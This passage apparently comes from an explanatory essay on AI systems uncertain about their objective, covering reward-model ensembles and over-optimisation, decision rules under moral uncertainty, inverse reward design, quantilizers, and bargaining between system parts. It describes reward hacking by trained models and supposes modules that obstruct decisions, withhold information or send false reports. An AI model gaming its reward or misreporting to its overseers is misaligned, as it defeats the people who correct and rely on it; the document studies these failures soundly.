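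Using different models therefore helped most, while different programming languages helped less and different prompts hardly at all. But even the best pair of models was less reliable (0.97) than the stronger of the two alone (0.98). Most of the models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may share fewer faults. Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models had more distinctive failures than weaker ones, although repeated attempts by one strong model still tended to fail together.

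They also read about 650 faulty solutions. One task was to work out how values on a grid were connected. In that task, 34 solutions failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same underlying fault of relying on overall quantities, such as the grid's size, instead of its layout. Parts that disagree in detail can therefore still share a mistake, and a vote may not reveal it.

These programs are written to a specification, much as a system's parts work from a stated objective. But in both studies, answers can be checked against a reference program or a test. There is no reference program for "Maximise the number of patients cured", so shared errors in reading an objective may be more common and harder to find.

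### Ensembles of reward models

AI developers face this problem when they train a model to produce answers that people like. People cannot score millions of answers, so the developers train a reward model, a second model that learns to predict which answers people prefer. It gives each answer y a score r(y), and training adjusts the scores so that

P(people prefer y₂ to y₁) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(y₁) − r(y₂)))

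matches the choices people made. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a lead of 2 points gives 0.88. The developers can then generate several answers and pick the one with the highest score, which is called best-of-n sampling, or they can use reinforcement learning to train the first model to earn high scores.

In the terms used here, the reward model is a represented objective. It is accurate on answers like those it learned from, but a model trained hard against it will learn to produce answers that it scores too highly. The reward then keeps rising while the quality of the answers falls, which is called over-optimisation or reward hacking. An ensemble of reward models might reduce this, because an answer that exploits one model's error may not get an inflated score from the others.

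A system needs a rule for combining the scores. Suppose three reward models give one answer scores of 9, 3 and 3, and another answer 4, 4 and 4. The mean favours the first answer by 5 to 4. The lowest score, a form of worst-case choice, favours the second by 4 to 3. A third rule subtracts a penalty for disagreement from the mean:

score = mean − λ × variance.

The variance of 9, 3 and 3 is 8, so with λ = 0.5 the first answer's score is 5 − 4 = 1. The second answer keeps its score of 4 because the models agree on it. But an answer that all three models wrongly score at 9 would win under all of these rules.

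The scores also need a common scale. The formula depends only on the difference between the scores of two answers to the same question, so a reward model could add 100 points to every answer to that question without changing its predictions, and taking the lowest of three scores would then be meaningless. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) addressed this in *Helping or Herding?* by adding a small training term that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero.

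Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) compared the three rules in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They used a large reward model in place of human judgement and trained ensembles of five much smaller models on its choices. The five models in each ensemble had the same data and differed only in their random seeds, which set the starting values of the final scoring layer and the order of the examples. In some runs, the researchers reversed a quarter of the choices to imitate how often people disagree.

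Best-of-n sampling picked from as many as 12,500 answers. Taking the lowest score or penalising variance prevented over-optimisation entirely, but taking the mean did not when the data contained errors. All three rules raised the quality of the chosen answers, as judged by the large model, by up to about 30 per cent with clean data and 75 per cent with noisy data. With reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules reduced over-optimisation on their own and eliminated it when combined with a small penalty for moving away from the original model. A single reward model needed a penalty twenty times as large, which noticeably lowered quality.

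These results are encouraging, but the experiment could not detect every kind of shared error. The large model set the standard for a good answer, so any mistake it made about human preferences would have counted as correct. The benefit was also greatest with noisy data, which suggests that much of it came from cancelling random errors.

### Errors that every reward model shared

Eisenstein and colleagues used preferences from real people and varied how much the members of an ensemble had in common. During pretraining, a language model learns from a large body of general text. Developers then fine-tune it for a particular task. The researchers pretrained five models from scratch with different random seeds and fine-tuned each one five times. This let them compare ensembles whose members were pretrained separately with ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning.

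All 25 reward models were about equally accurate on answers like those in the training data, but they differed when choosing among new answers. Given 16 summaries of the same text, two models with separate pretraining picked different summaries more than half the time. Testing parts on familiar cases would not have revealed these differences.

In one summarising task, the researchers picked the best of up to 64 summaries and used a larger reward model to compare it with the original model's output. The larger model scored the chosen summary higher 85.3 per cent of the time when a single reward model was used to pick it, 87.3 per cent with an ensemble that shared pretraining, and 90 per cent with an ensemble that was pretrained separately. Using the mean or a more cautious rule to combine the ensemble's scores made little difference. The differences between members mattered more, which fits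 the jury theorem.

But even separate pretraining left errors that every member shared. The researchers describe five:

- A model trained to be helpful began to write its answers as lists. About 8 per cent of the answers in the human data had this format, but the share rose to roughly half.
- A model trained to write good summaries made them about twice as long.
- The same model copied much longer passages from the original text.
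- A model trained to write factually accurate summaries made them shorter.
- It also left out numbers, presumably because a summary with fewer details has fewer to get wrong.

Each ensemble rewarded these habits because all its members did. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training pushed the answers far from anything in the human data, where all the reward models extrapolated in the same wrong direction. The members had different random seeds and were pretrained on different samples of text, but they had learned from the same human preferences. For example, people slightly preferred summaries that copied from the original, and training made that preference dominant.

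It is still unclear how different the members need to be. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reports that one reward model with three separate scoring layers performed about as well as three complete models. But the judge was a larger model of the same family, so this test too may have missed errors that the whole family shared. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews such methods and cites a comparison in which ensembles did better when their members differed in more than the scoring layer. It also describes newer designs that average the members' internal parameters or send each question to specialised sub-models. These designs make ensembles less computationally demanding or more capable, but they do not by themselves give the members different sources of evidence about what people want.

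### Disagreement as a warning sign

A system can also stop when its parts disagree, instead of following the majority. Knight and Leveson describe two early examples. In the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps on the wings, and the system disconnected if their outputs stayed too far apart. On the railways around Gothenburg, the signals turned red if two programs gave different results. Both systems had a safe fallback, but a hospital that must treat a patient today may not have one.

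The 1986 data suggest that such an alarm can work very well. Knight and Leveson's counts imply that when one program failed, another chosen at random failed on the same input only about 1.8 per cent of the time, so comparing two programs would have exposed at least 98 per cent of failures. If the programs had failed independently, the comparison would have missed only about 0.05 per cent of failures. The alarm was therefore much weaker than the theory predicted, but still very useful.

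The 2026 results are less reassuring. Of the 48 programs that Ron and colleagues tested, 21 failed at least once. In 121 of the 210 possible pairs of these 21, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs, so comparing them would reveal a failure only if their wrong outputs differed. Nogueira and colleagues found that failures coincided even more strongly on extreme inputs, such as the largest values a task allowed. An alarm based on disagreement may therefore be weakest in unusual cases, where it matters most.

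Growing disagreement between reward models can show that training has begun to exploit the errors of individual models. When Coste and colleagues trained a model on the mean score, the variance between the reward models rose to two to three times its starting level. With noisy data and a penalty on variance, it rose by only about 20 per cent. Eisenstein and colleagues also found that the reward models' rankings diverged during training, especially between models with separate pretraining. But disagreement did not reveal the problem with the lists, the long summaries and the missing numbers, because every reward model scored them highly. Both experiments used small reward models, with at most about 3 billion parameters, so their figures may not apply to current systems.

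A rise in disagreement is therefore a good reason to investigate, but someone has to check a sample of the cases on which the parts agree to estimate how often they share an error. In the hospital example with misleading records, about 14 of every 100 unanimous verdicts would be wrong. The managers could discover this by reviewing a few dozen of those verdicts themselves.

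## Choosing between readings that remain in doubt

Suppose the hospital system's modules have pooled credences of 0.45 for reading A and 0.55 for reading B. More patients are waiting, so the system has to choose a plan before anyone can settle what "cured" means. The table lists four rules it could follow. In the formulas, r is a reading, p(r) is the system's credence in it, and U_r(a) is plan a's score under r.

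| Rule | Formula | X | Y | Z | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Maximise Σ_r p(r) × U_r(a) | 51.5 | 51 | 49.1 | X |
| Likelier reading | Maximise U_r(a) for the reading with the highest p(r) | 20 | 60 | 50 | Y |
| Best worst case | Maximise the lowest U_r(a) over all r | 20 | 40 | 48 | Z |
| Smallest maximum regret | Minimise the largest value of (best score under r) − U_r(a) | 40 | 50 | 42 | X |

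Each plan wins under at least one rule, even though the outcomes of all three are certain.

### Expected value

The expected-value rule treats doubt about readings like doubt about facts. Philosophers call its moral version maximising expected choiceworthiness, where choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for an option according to a moral theory. Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, gives the example of a lottery winner who could donate to a malaria charity or help close relatives. Under an impartial theory, to which she gives a credence of 0.4, the charity scores 1,000 and the family 10. Under a family-centred theory, to which she gives 0.6, the charity scores 40 and the family 60. The charity's expected score is 424 and the family's is 40, so the rule tells her to donate to the charity, although she thinks the family-centred theory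 is more likely to be right.

One argument for the rule is that people don't use one decision theory for the weather and another for elections, so they would need a reason to use a different one for morality. Another is that the rule accounts for the stakes. People wear seatbelts even though they probably won't crash, because a crash would be much worse than a little discomfort. In the hospital, choosing X over Y gains 50 patients if A is correct and loses 40 if B is. Weighted by the credences, the gain is 22.5 patients and the loss is 22.

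X is therefore better by half a patient, and the two plans tie if the credence in A falls to 4/9, or about 0.444. Near the tie, the choice hardly matters because the plans are almost equally good. But at a credence of 0.39, the figure from Bayes' rule, X would be about five patients worse than Y. Two objections are more serious: the rule needs a common scale, and an improbable reading with enormous stakes can dominate the result.

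### Acting on the likelier reading

Acting on the more likely reading avoids both of those problems. The agent never has to compare one reading's scores with another's, and a reading with a tiny credence has no influence. Under the moral version, which its critics named My Favourite Theory, people should follow whichever moral theory they find most credible.

However, the choice can depend on how finely designers divide the readings. Suppose they split B into its clinic-visit and telephone versions, with credences of 0.30 and 0.25. Reading A is now the most likely at 0.45, so the system switches from Y to X without having learned anything about the patients or what the managers meant.

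The rule can also do badly over a series of choices. Suppose the system has a credence of 0.55 in A on Monday, and accepts a change that cures one more patient under A and ten fewer under B. On Tuesday, new evidence raises its credence in B to 0.55, and it accepts a change that cures one more patient under B and ten fewer under A. Together, the two changes cure nine fewer patients under either reading, so the system would have done better to refuse both. Gustafsson (2022), who had earlier worked out versions of the rule with Olle Torpman, argues in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that the moral rule sometimes prescribes a sequence of choices that is worse in expected moral value than the opposite choices.

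### Worst cases and regret

The worst-case rule favors the plan with the best guaranteed result, so it can be applied without credences. That is Plan Z, which cures at least 48 patients per 100 whichever reading is correct, more than either of the other plans guarantees. The rule is attractive if there is reason to distrust the system's credences, for instance because all its modules learned from the same records.

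Ignoring credences is also the rule's main weakness. If the system were 99 per cent sure of reading A, it would still choose Z and give up 42 cures to guard against the remaining 1 per cent. In this example, the hospital could guard against both readings better by giving plan X to 20 of every 100 patients and plan Y to the other 80. If each plan works as well as before, the count is then 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 40 = 50 cures under reading A and 52 under reading B. Since this mixture beats Z under both readings, Z cannot have the highest expected value, whatever the system's credences.

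The regret rule compares plans by how far each could fall short of the best available one. Plan X falls short by at most 40 patients, Plan Z by at most 42 and Plan Y by at most 50. The rule's advantage over the worst-case rule is that the decision does not automatically depend on a reading under which every plan scores badly.

But regret depends on plans that the system would never adopt. Suppose someone proposes a fourth plan that scores 10 under A and 70 under B. Its maximum regret is 80, so the system rejects it. But the plan raises the best score under B from 60 to 70, which raises X's maximum regret to 50 and leaves Z's at 42. The system would then switch from X to Z because of a plan it had rejected.

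### The problem of a common scale

Three of these rules compare numbers from different readings. A utility function has no fixed zero or unit, so credences do not determine an average until someone puts the readings on a common scale.

The choice of zero affects only the worst-case rule. If the designers added 30 to every score under B, X's lowest score would be 50, Z's 48 and Y's 40, so the rule would pick X instead of Z. The choice of unit can change the result of every rule except acting on the more likely reading.

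The agent can set the units by rescaling each reading so that its worst plan scores 0 and its best scores 1. Plan Z is 8 patients above the worst plan under A, out of a range of 50, and 30 above it under B, out of a range of 40. Its rescaled scores are therefore 0.16 and 0.75, with a weighted average of 0.4845. Plan X scores 1 and 0, for an average of 0.45, and plan Y scores 0 and 1, for an average of 0.55, so Y now wins.

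Rescaling is a mistake in this case. Both readings count patients, and the reason for choosing X was that 50 patients are more than 40. Rescaling treats the two differences as equal, so one patient under B counts as much as 1.25 under A. The managers might accept that rate because being well after a year may matter more than being well on the day of discharge, but the ratio of 50 to 40 is no reason to accept it. The rate would also change if someone added a useless plan that scored 40 under A and 0 under B. Reading B's range would grow to 60, X's average would rise to 0.63, and X would beat Y again.

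The situation is different if reading B counts years of life. Suppose each patient who is free of symptoms after a year gains ten years, so that X, Y and Z score 200, 600 and 500 under B. Averaging these with the scores under A gives 150.5 for X, 348 for Y and 296.6 for Z, so Y wins. But if the system measures life in decades, the scores under B are 20, 60 and 50, as in the original table, and X wins. A change of units is not a reason to change the treatment. The choice should depend on how many years of life are worth as much as one patient free of symptoms at discharge, which neither reading specifies. If the number is more than about 9.8, X is the better plan, and if it is less, Y is.

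Makins calls this the Scale Problem and distinguishes it from a deeper problem. Two moral theories may differ so much on what makes an option worth choosing that comparing their scores is meaningless.

Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, thinks that systems making high-stakes decisions should sometimes leave outcomes unranked. He argues that attempts to trade objectives off against each other repeatedly face the problem of setting an exchange rate between them. A system could instead rank one plan above another only if it did better under every reading. It would then reject plan W, which scores 30 and 10, but would leave X, Y and Z unranked. The options Eckersley lists for what it might do next include doing nothing, choosing at random, asking a person and searching harder for a clearly preferable action, though he admits that none is ideal. In the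 hospital, searching harder would at least find the mixture of X and Y that beats Z, but the system would still have to choose how much of each to use.

### One agent unsure of its own utility function

Armstrong studied the common-scale problem for a single agent that is uncertain about its own utility function. The problem resembles reaching an agreement between people, but nobody can threaten the agent or drive a hard bargain with it. (Rules that treat the readings as bargaining parties, or as members of a parliament, take a different route.) In his treatment, the agent rescales each candidate function separately and adds the results:

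U = Σ_i p_i × û_i,

where p_i is the credence in candidate i and û_i is that candidate after rescaling.

The remaining question is how to rescale. A post in the same series, *intertheoretic utility comparison examples*, compares five methods. One sets the gap between the best and worst options to 1, as in the hospital example. Two others set the gap between the best and the average, or between the average and the worst. The remaining two fix how spread out the utilities are, using either the average difference between pairs of options or the variance. The post tests each method against four requirements:

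- Reversing a utility function should simply reverse its rescaled version.
- Listing the same option twice should make no difference.
- Ruling out one result of an event that no candidate function cares about should make no difference. This requirement has a weak and a strong form, which count separately.

Only the best-to-worst method meets all four requirements. Rescaling by variance fails the requirement about duplicates and the strong form of the requirement about irrelevant events. In the hospital example, if the system had a credence of 0.5 in each of the original readings and rescaled by variance, it would choose Y. But if a clerk entered Y in the list of plans four times, the spread of scores would change and the system would choose X.

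Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical Normalization Methods in Interpersonal and Intertheoretic Comparisons*, favour normalising by variance. They reject the best-to-worst method because it gives too much influence to theories that put almost every option in one of two classes. Their example is Sophie, who has a credence of 0.01 in a theory that absolutely forbids lying, and 0.99 in a form of utilitarianism on which the worst outcome is ten billion lives of agony. A murderer is at the door, and she could save her family by lying. The best-to-worst method treats the lie under absolutism as equal in badness to those ten billion lives under utilitarianism. On this method, she should tell the truth even if her credence in absolutism were only 0.000001 per cent.

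Their own standard is "equal say", meaning that theories with equal credence should have equal influence over decisions. They make this precise in two ways. The first treats a theory's scores for n options as a point in n-dimensional space. A theory that scores every option the same has no influence, so they measure a theory's say by its distance from the nearest such theory. With straight-line distance, this distance is proportional to the standard deviation of the theory's scores, which is the square root of their variance. The second measures how much a tiny increase in a theory's credence would improve decisions by that theory's standard. Only variance normalisation makes this improvement the same for every theory.

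Neither argument is conclusive. If distance is measured by the largest single difference instead of in a straight line, the distance argument supports the best-to-worst method, which Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reject. One might also object that a theory, unlike a person, can't be treated unfairly. If a theory implies that little is at stake, the agent should represent it that way. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether equal say bears on how theories really compare. Their case for equal say is stronger where there is no fact about how the theories compare, or where the agent wants to limit the influence of extreme theories.

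Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also prefer to calculate the variance over all the decisions an agent might face, weighted by how likely each decision was before the agent had any evidence. This lets a theory treat some decisions as more important than others, and it prevents circular preferences. Suppose three readings have equal credence and rank the plans XYZ, YZX and ZXY. If the system compares two plans at a time and rescales the scores each time, each reading gives 1 to the plan it ranks higher and 0 to the other. The system will then prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Hardly any agent could calculate the variance over every possible decision in practice, but Cotton-Barratt and colleagues accept this because they want to define the correct choice, not to provide a procedure for making it.

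If the hospital system used variance on only the three plans, subtracting each reading's mean first, Y would score 0.14, Z −0.02 and X −0.13. The result is the same whether reading B counts patients, years or decades, so variance is a reasonable default where the units have nothing in common. It's still a poor substitute for asking the managers how many years they would trade for a cured patient, because only their answer would reflect what they care about.

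### Swamping

Suppose the system considers a third reading, C, which counts everyone in the world whom the hospital's choice might one day protect from drug-resistant infections. The system gives C a credence of only 0.0001, but under C, plan Z scores 1,000,000 and the other plans score 0. That adds 100 to Z's expected score, which rises to about 149, while X and Y stay near 51. The system will choose Z because of C, even though it is 99.99 per cent sure that C is wrong.

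Philosophers call this swamping, or fanaticism. Makins points out that it is the same feature as sensitivity to stakes, which was an argument for the expected-value rule. Infinite utilities cause a different problem, because they can leave an expected value undefined. Swamping can happen with large finite utilities, where the expected value is still defined.

The scale used to compare two theories can determine which one dominates the agent's choices. Total utilitarianism values the sum of everyone's wellbeing, and average utilitarianism values the mean. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues consider an agent that sets the scale so that the two theories agree about worlds that contain one person. In a world of billions, nearly every choice that affects the size of the population will follow total utilitarianism, even if the agent thinks average utilitarianism is far more likely. If the agent instead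 sets the scale so that they agree about worlds with 10^100 people, average utilitarianism dominates.

Rescaling limits swamping. With the best-to-worst method, for example, C can add at most 0.0001 to any plan's score. But if C is correct, the system will have ignored a million people because of how it rescaled their number. The system could instead disregard any reading below some minimum credence, but designers could then remove a reading by dividing it into enough variants that each falls below the minimum. Ignoring small probabilities can also do a good deal of harm, as it would in a hospital that ignored every risk below one in a thousand.

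Makins proposes that an agent score an option by how much it would desire that option supposing a theory were true, rather than by how much value the theory assigns to it. All the scores then come from one agent's desires, so they share a scale. An extreme theory dominates only if the agent would care that much about its stakes. This seems a sensible way for a person to limit the influence of fanatical theories. The hospital system has no desires of its own, so its managers would have to say how strongly they would want plan Z if reading C were correct. They might well answer that they never meant to make the hospital responsible for the whole world. That answer would be a reason to lower the system's credence in C as well as to shrink C's scores.

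### Adjusting credences to the action

*Accounting for Context* (Szabo and Modgil, 2026) argues that an agent should sometimes change its moral credences from one action to the next. In its example, a small firefighting robot is in a burning hospital in a country under blockade. One room contains scarce insulin that many diabetics may need, and another contains an unconscious patient. The robot can save only one. Its credence is 0.6 in utilitarianism, which favours the insulin, and 0.4 in a rule that requires it to rescue people in immediate danger. But the value of the insulin depends on how long the blockade will last, which the robot has neither the time nor the computing power to predict well.

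They therefore multiply the credence in utilitarianism by a reliability factor of 0.1 for the left room only, then rescale the credences to add up to 1. The credence in utilitarianism falls from 0.6 to 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.4) ≈ 0.13 for the left room and stays at 0.6 for the right. A more cautious version replaces the credence with the reliability factor whenever the factor is lower. In their example, this version gives scores of 0.2 for the left room and 1.2 for the right, so the robot saves the patient. It would also do so without the adjustment, when the scores are 0.6 and 1.2.

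The adjustment can also lead an agent to choose an option that every theory ranks lower. In another version of the example, one theory scores the left room 1 and the right room 0, and a second theory scores them 4 and 3. Both favour the left room. But if the agent gives the first theory a credence of 0.6 for the left room and 0.13 for the right, it chooses the right room, because the left room's total is 2.2 and the right room's is 2.61. Szabo and Modgil prove that such reversals can happen under a broad class of rules, including expected value with either of their adjustments.

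They compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses in the combined data. Admissions to the University of California, Berkeley, once came close to this. Women had a higher admission rate than men in several departments but a lower one overall, largely because more of them applied to departments that admitted few people. On this view, the reversal shows the limits of methods that ignore context and is not necessarily a defect.

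The comparison does not convincingly defend the robot's choice. Subtracting 3 from both of the second theory's scores leaves its recommendation unchanged, but the totals become 1 for the left room and 0 for the right. The reversal therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of zero. Szabo and Modgil are right that the robot should trust a poor forecast less, but it can do this by lowering its estimate of how many lives the insulin will save, as it would with any other doubt about facts. If every theory still favoured the left room after that correction, the robot would have no reason to choose the right room.

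### Inverse reward design

AI researchers have also built caution into the way a system plans. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) treat the reward function a designer writes as evidence of what the designer wants, not as a definition of it. In their example, a designer tests a robot on dirt and grass. Her reward function rewards it for reaching a target quickly and keeping off the grass where possible. She never thought of lava, so the function does not account for it. A robot that took the function literally might drive through lava.

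The method assumes that designers tend to write reward functions that work well in the environment they have in mind:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × V).

Here V is the expected true reward from a robot following the written function in that environment, and β measures how good the designer is at writing such functions. The test environment had no lava, so functions that penalise lava fit the evidence as well as functions that ignore it. The robot therefore remains uncertain about lava but knows what the designer wants on dirt and grass.

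Maximising expected reward would ignore this uncertainty, since it is the same as following the average of all the candidates. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot draw a sample of plausible reward functions and choose the path with the best worst case, meaning the highest minimum total reward across the sample. A stricter version takes the lowest reward separately at each step of the path. It worked better in their tests, probably because it didn't need any single function in the sample to assign low reward to every kind of terrain at once.

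They also found that a worst-case planner's choice can depend on an arbitrary zero. If the designer happens to encode one of two actions as all zeros, the planner will choose that action unless the other is better under every function in the sample. The robot therefore needs a reference point. One option is to give its starting position the same score under every function, so that it tends to stay put when it is very unsure. In their tests, comparing each path with the average conditions of the original test environment worked best, though they expected the best choice to vary with the situation.

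In simulations on a small grid, the cautious robot avoided lava far better than the literal one, even when no sensor reading identified lava. All the methods did worse when the robot first had to classify each square as dirt, grass or target, because it sometimes mistook lava for the target. The cautious method also depends on having a candidate reward function close to the true one.

In one test that closely resembles the hospital's problem, two sensors always agreed about the terrain during design but then disagreed about certain new squares. The cautious robot went to a target that both sensors recognised. The managers' instruction may similarly come from a time when patients who left without symptoms nearly always stayed well. The instruction would then support readings A and B equally well, and a treatment on which they disagree, such as plan X, would be like one of the new squares.

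The drawback of such caution is that the robot avoids anything unfamiliar. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that it would avoid a giant pot of gold as well as lava, and they expected asking the designer to be a better use of the robot's uncertainty. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes the same aim as keeping to states where the plausible reward functions give similar scores. This has the same drawback, since the functions may score a state differently only because nobody has visited it.

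### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then at MIRI, proposed a form of caution that does not require a list of readings. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of an agent whose objective is to make money on the stock market, with no penalty for causing a crash. Taylor's proposed agent, called a quantilizer, starts from a collection of ordinary actions, such as things people have done in the same situation. It ranks them by its represented objective and picks at random from the top fraction q, so if q is 0.1, it picks from the best tenth. If q is 1, it imitates people, and as q approaches 0, it behaves more like an agent that always takes the highest-scoring action.

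A quantilizer is at most 1/q times as likely as the people it imitates to take any given action. If one in 1,000 of the plans that doctors normally use would end in disaster, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 would choose such a plan at most once in 100 times. An agent that always took the highest-scoring plan might choose a disastrous one every time, if that plan scored well. Demski and Garrabrant compare quantilizing to picking at random from a large heap of apples that contains one rotten apple. The limit applies to each choice separately, so the risk builds up over thousands of choices.

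Carey (2019) explains in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that if ordinary actions do an average amount of harm k that the represented objective fails to count, a quantilizer does at most k/q of such harm on average. If normal practice loses 0.2 cures per 100 patients in ways that the objective misses, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 would lose an average of at most 2 per 100. Taylor proved that no other strategy gives a better guarantee from the same information.

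The guarantee assumes that the objective never overlooks anything good. Suppose doctors also help patients in ways the objective does not count, such as explaining how to take a drug. These benefits may offset rare harms in ordinary practice, so k looks small. A quantilizer that selects for the objective could lose the benefits and keep the harms. Carey shows that if uncounted effects can be good or bad without limit, only plain imitation has any guarantee.

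Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, using human demonstrations. In one, the agent had to make a simple figure hop forward, but its reward measured how far the figure leaned. An agent trained to maximise that reward leaned over and fell. Quantilizers did better than the maximising agents on all three tasks. But they clearly beat plain imitation only on the hopping task, with q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two, including a pinball game that was the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied. The experiments support avoiding strong optimisation of a faulty objective, but give less reason to prefer a quantilizer to an agent that copies people.

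It is also unclear how designers should choose the ordinary actions and the value of q. Demski and Garrabrant ask where a trusted collection of actions would come from. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) analyses quantilizers whose reward signal may be wrong, and lists as an open problem how an agent could set its own threshold as it learns. A small q brings back most of the danger, while a large one rules out most improvements on current practice. If plan Y were a treatment that no doctor had ever used, a quantilizer would never choose it.

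*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) concludes that making agents optimise less strongly would significantly reduce their performance, because it restricts all their planning, and does not expect this to be worthwhile. It discusses two narrower alternatives. Developers could train agents to do well by a robust criterion, or they could exclude outcomes beyond a set time from training, which removes the incentive for elaborate long-term schemes. Farquhar and colleagues (2025), whose work the paper cites, combined the second approach with human approval of each step and avoided multi-step reward hacking, including in a programming task. In the hospital, training that stopped at discharge would never take account of a later relapse. Reading B could then influence the system only if the people who approved its plans considered how patients would be a year later.

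## Whether the parts should bargain like separate agents

With credences of 0.45 and 0.55, the system chose plan X under the expected-value rule. Plan X cures 90 patients per 100 under reading A and 20 under reading B. The follow-up module holds reading B and ranks X last. If the module is only there to help work out what the managers meant, the only downside of overruling it is the chance that it was right, which the credences already include. But if it pursues reading B for its own sake, it may resist the decision, and the system might do better to offer it something in return.

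### Estimators and parties

The estimator view holds that only a part's evidence should count. One can set out the argument for it as follows:

1. The system has one stated objective, and its designers gave it parts in order to pursue that objective.
2. A part's reading is a claim about what the stated objective requires, so it is either correct or mistaken.
3. Doing well by a mistaken reading has no value in itself.
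4. A part should therefore influence the system's choices only as far as its judgements are evidence of what the objective requires.

The party view holds that the system needs its parts' consent:

1. Each part acts to bring about outcomes that its own represented objective scores highly.
2. The rest of the system cannot fully control a part, which may be able to block decisions, withhold information or send false reports.
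3. A part will do these things if it expects them to bring a better result, by its own scores, than cooperating would.
4. When parts obstruct one another, the system does worse under every reading.
5. The system should therefore use a decision rule that every part would rather accept than obstruct.

Someone could accept both arguments, because one concerns what counts in favour of a plan and the other concerns what keeps a system working. The estimator view is weakest where a reading is neither correct nor mistaken, for instance because the managers never decided what "cured" meant. The party view depends on whether the parts have the power and motive to obstruct the system. A discharge module that can only send a table of scores to a planner has little power to do so, and it may also have no motive. If its objective is a pointer, like that of the executor of a will, it aims to do what the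 managers meant, and reading A is only its best guess at that. Overruling the module would then serve its own objective if the evidence favoured reading B.

### Parties who share their beliefs

The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 what a joint decision must look like if the parties agree on all the probabilities. Each party maximises expected utility, and so does the group, for some utility function of its own. Whenever every party is indifferent between two options, the group is indifferent too. The group's utility function must then be a weighted sum of the parties' functions, apart from a constant:

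U = w_A × U_A + w_B × U_B.

If the group also prefers an option whenever every party prefers it, the weights need not be negative.

A graph shows where the weights come from. Each hospital plan is a point, with its score under A on one axis and its score under B on the other. Mixtures, such as giving X to some patients and Y to the rest, form the straight line between X and Y. Along that line, every 50 more patients under A means 40 fewer under B, so X and Y tie at weights of 4/9 for A and 5/9 for B, just as they did with credences. X scores higher if A's weight is above 4/9, and Y does if it is below. Plan Z lies below the line, so no weights make it the best plan.

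The formula is the expected-value rule with bargaining weights in place of credences, but evidence about the objective need not change those weights. If someone finds a funding contract that supports reading B, a credence of 0.45 in reading A should fall, but a bargaining weight of 0.45 need not, because the contract does not make the discharge module any less able to obstruct.

A weighted sum also cannot hold the modules to a compromise between X and Y. Suppose they agree to give X to 20 of every 100 patients and Y to the other 80. Only the weights 4/9 and 5/9 allow this bargain, and they make the system indifferent between X, Y and every mixture of the two. It could then abandon the agreed mixture for plan X without lowering its expected utility.

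### Agreement for opposite reasons

Harsanyi's result depends on shared beliefs. Suppose the hospital is considering reorganising its wards, and the effect depends on whether there is an influenza epidemic this winter. The table gives the change in patients cured under each reading.

| | Epidemic | No epidemic |
|---|---|---|
| Reading A | +10 | −10 |
| Reading B | −10 | +10 |

The discharge module is certain of reading A and gives an epidemic a probability of 0.9, so it expects a gain of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8. The follow-up module is certain of reading B and gives an epidemic a probability of 0.1, so it also expects a gain of 8. Both modules would turn down a sure gain of 1 for this plan. But if the system averages their views on each question, it gives each reading a credence of 0.5 and an epidemic a probability of 0.5. The four cells of the table are then equally likely and the plan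 is worth 0, so the system should take the sure gain, even though both modules would reject it.

Economists call this spurious unanimity. The modules disagree about the objective and about how likely an epidemic is, and both want the plan only because these disagreements cancel out. If they agreed on any probability of an epidemic, at most one of them would still want the plan. The discharge module would want it if that probability were above one half, and the follow-up module would if it were below.

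The same case shows why no compromise can respect what both modules want. Let w be the system's weight on reading A and q its probability of an epidemic. The plan's value is then

10 × (2w − 1) × (2q − 1).

Both modules prefer the plan to any sure gain below 8, so a system that respects their shared preferences must value the plan at 8 or more. If q is within the range of the two forecasts, from 0.1 to 0.9, the value reaches 8 only when the system completely copies either the discharge module (w = 1, q = 0.9) or the follow-up module (w = 0, q = 0.1).

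In 1979, Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser proved a general result of this kind for groups that combine their members' beliefs and values separately. Philippe Mongin proved related results in 1995 for groups whose joint preferences must fit expected utility theory. Roughly, if the members of such a group differ enough in both beliefs and values, the only way, if any, for the group to respect all their unanimous preferences is to adopt one member's beliefs and values.

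This is a serious problem for the party view, which makes consent the goal. An estimator can respond by dropping the requirement to follow unanimous recommendations. The system would query each module separately about what the objective requires and how likely an epidemic is, then work out the recommendation itself.

Treating the questions separately is not always best, however. The value of 0 assumes that a module's accuracy about influenza is unrelated to its accuracy about the objective. Suppose instead that one module has a corrupted memory and the other is right about everything, but the system cannot tell which is which. The chance of an epidemic is then 0.9 if reading A is correct and 0.1 if reading B is correct, so the plan is worth 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 8 = 8. In that case the modules' agreement is good evidence for the plan. Without a common cause like this, the system has no reason to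 accept a module's reading and its forecast together.

### Weights that follow the forecasts

*Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) works out what parties should agree to when their beliefs differ. It considers two principals, such as companies or states, that jointly own a machine. The principals choose a policy, which determines what the machine does after each possible series of observations. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy would be better for one principal without being worse for the other.

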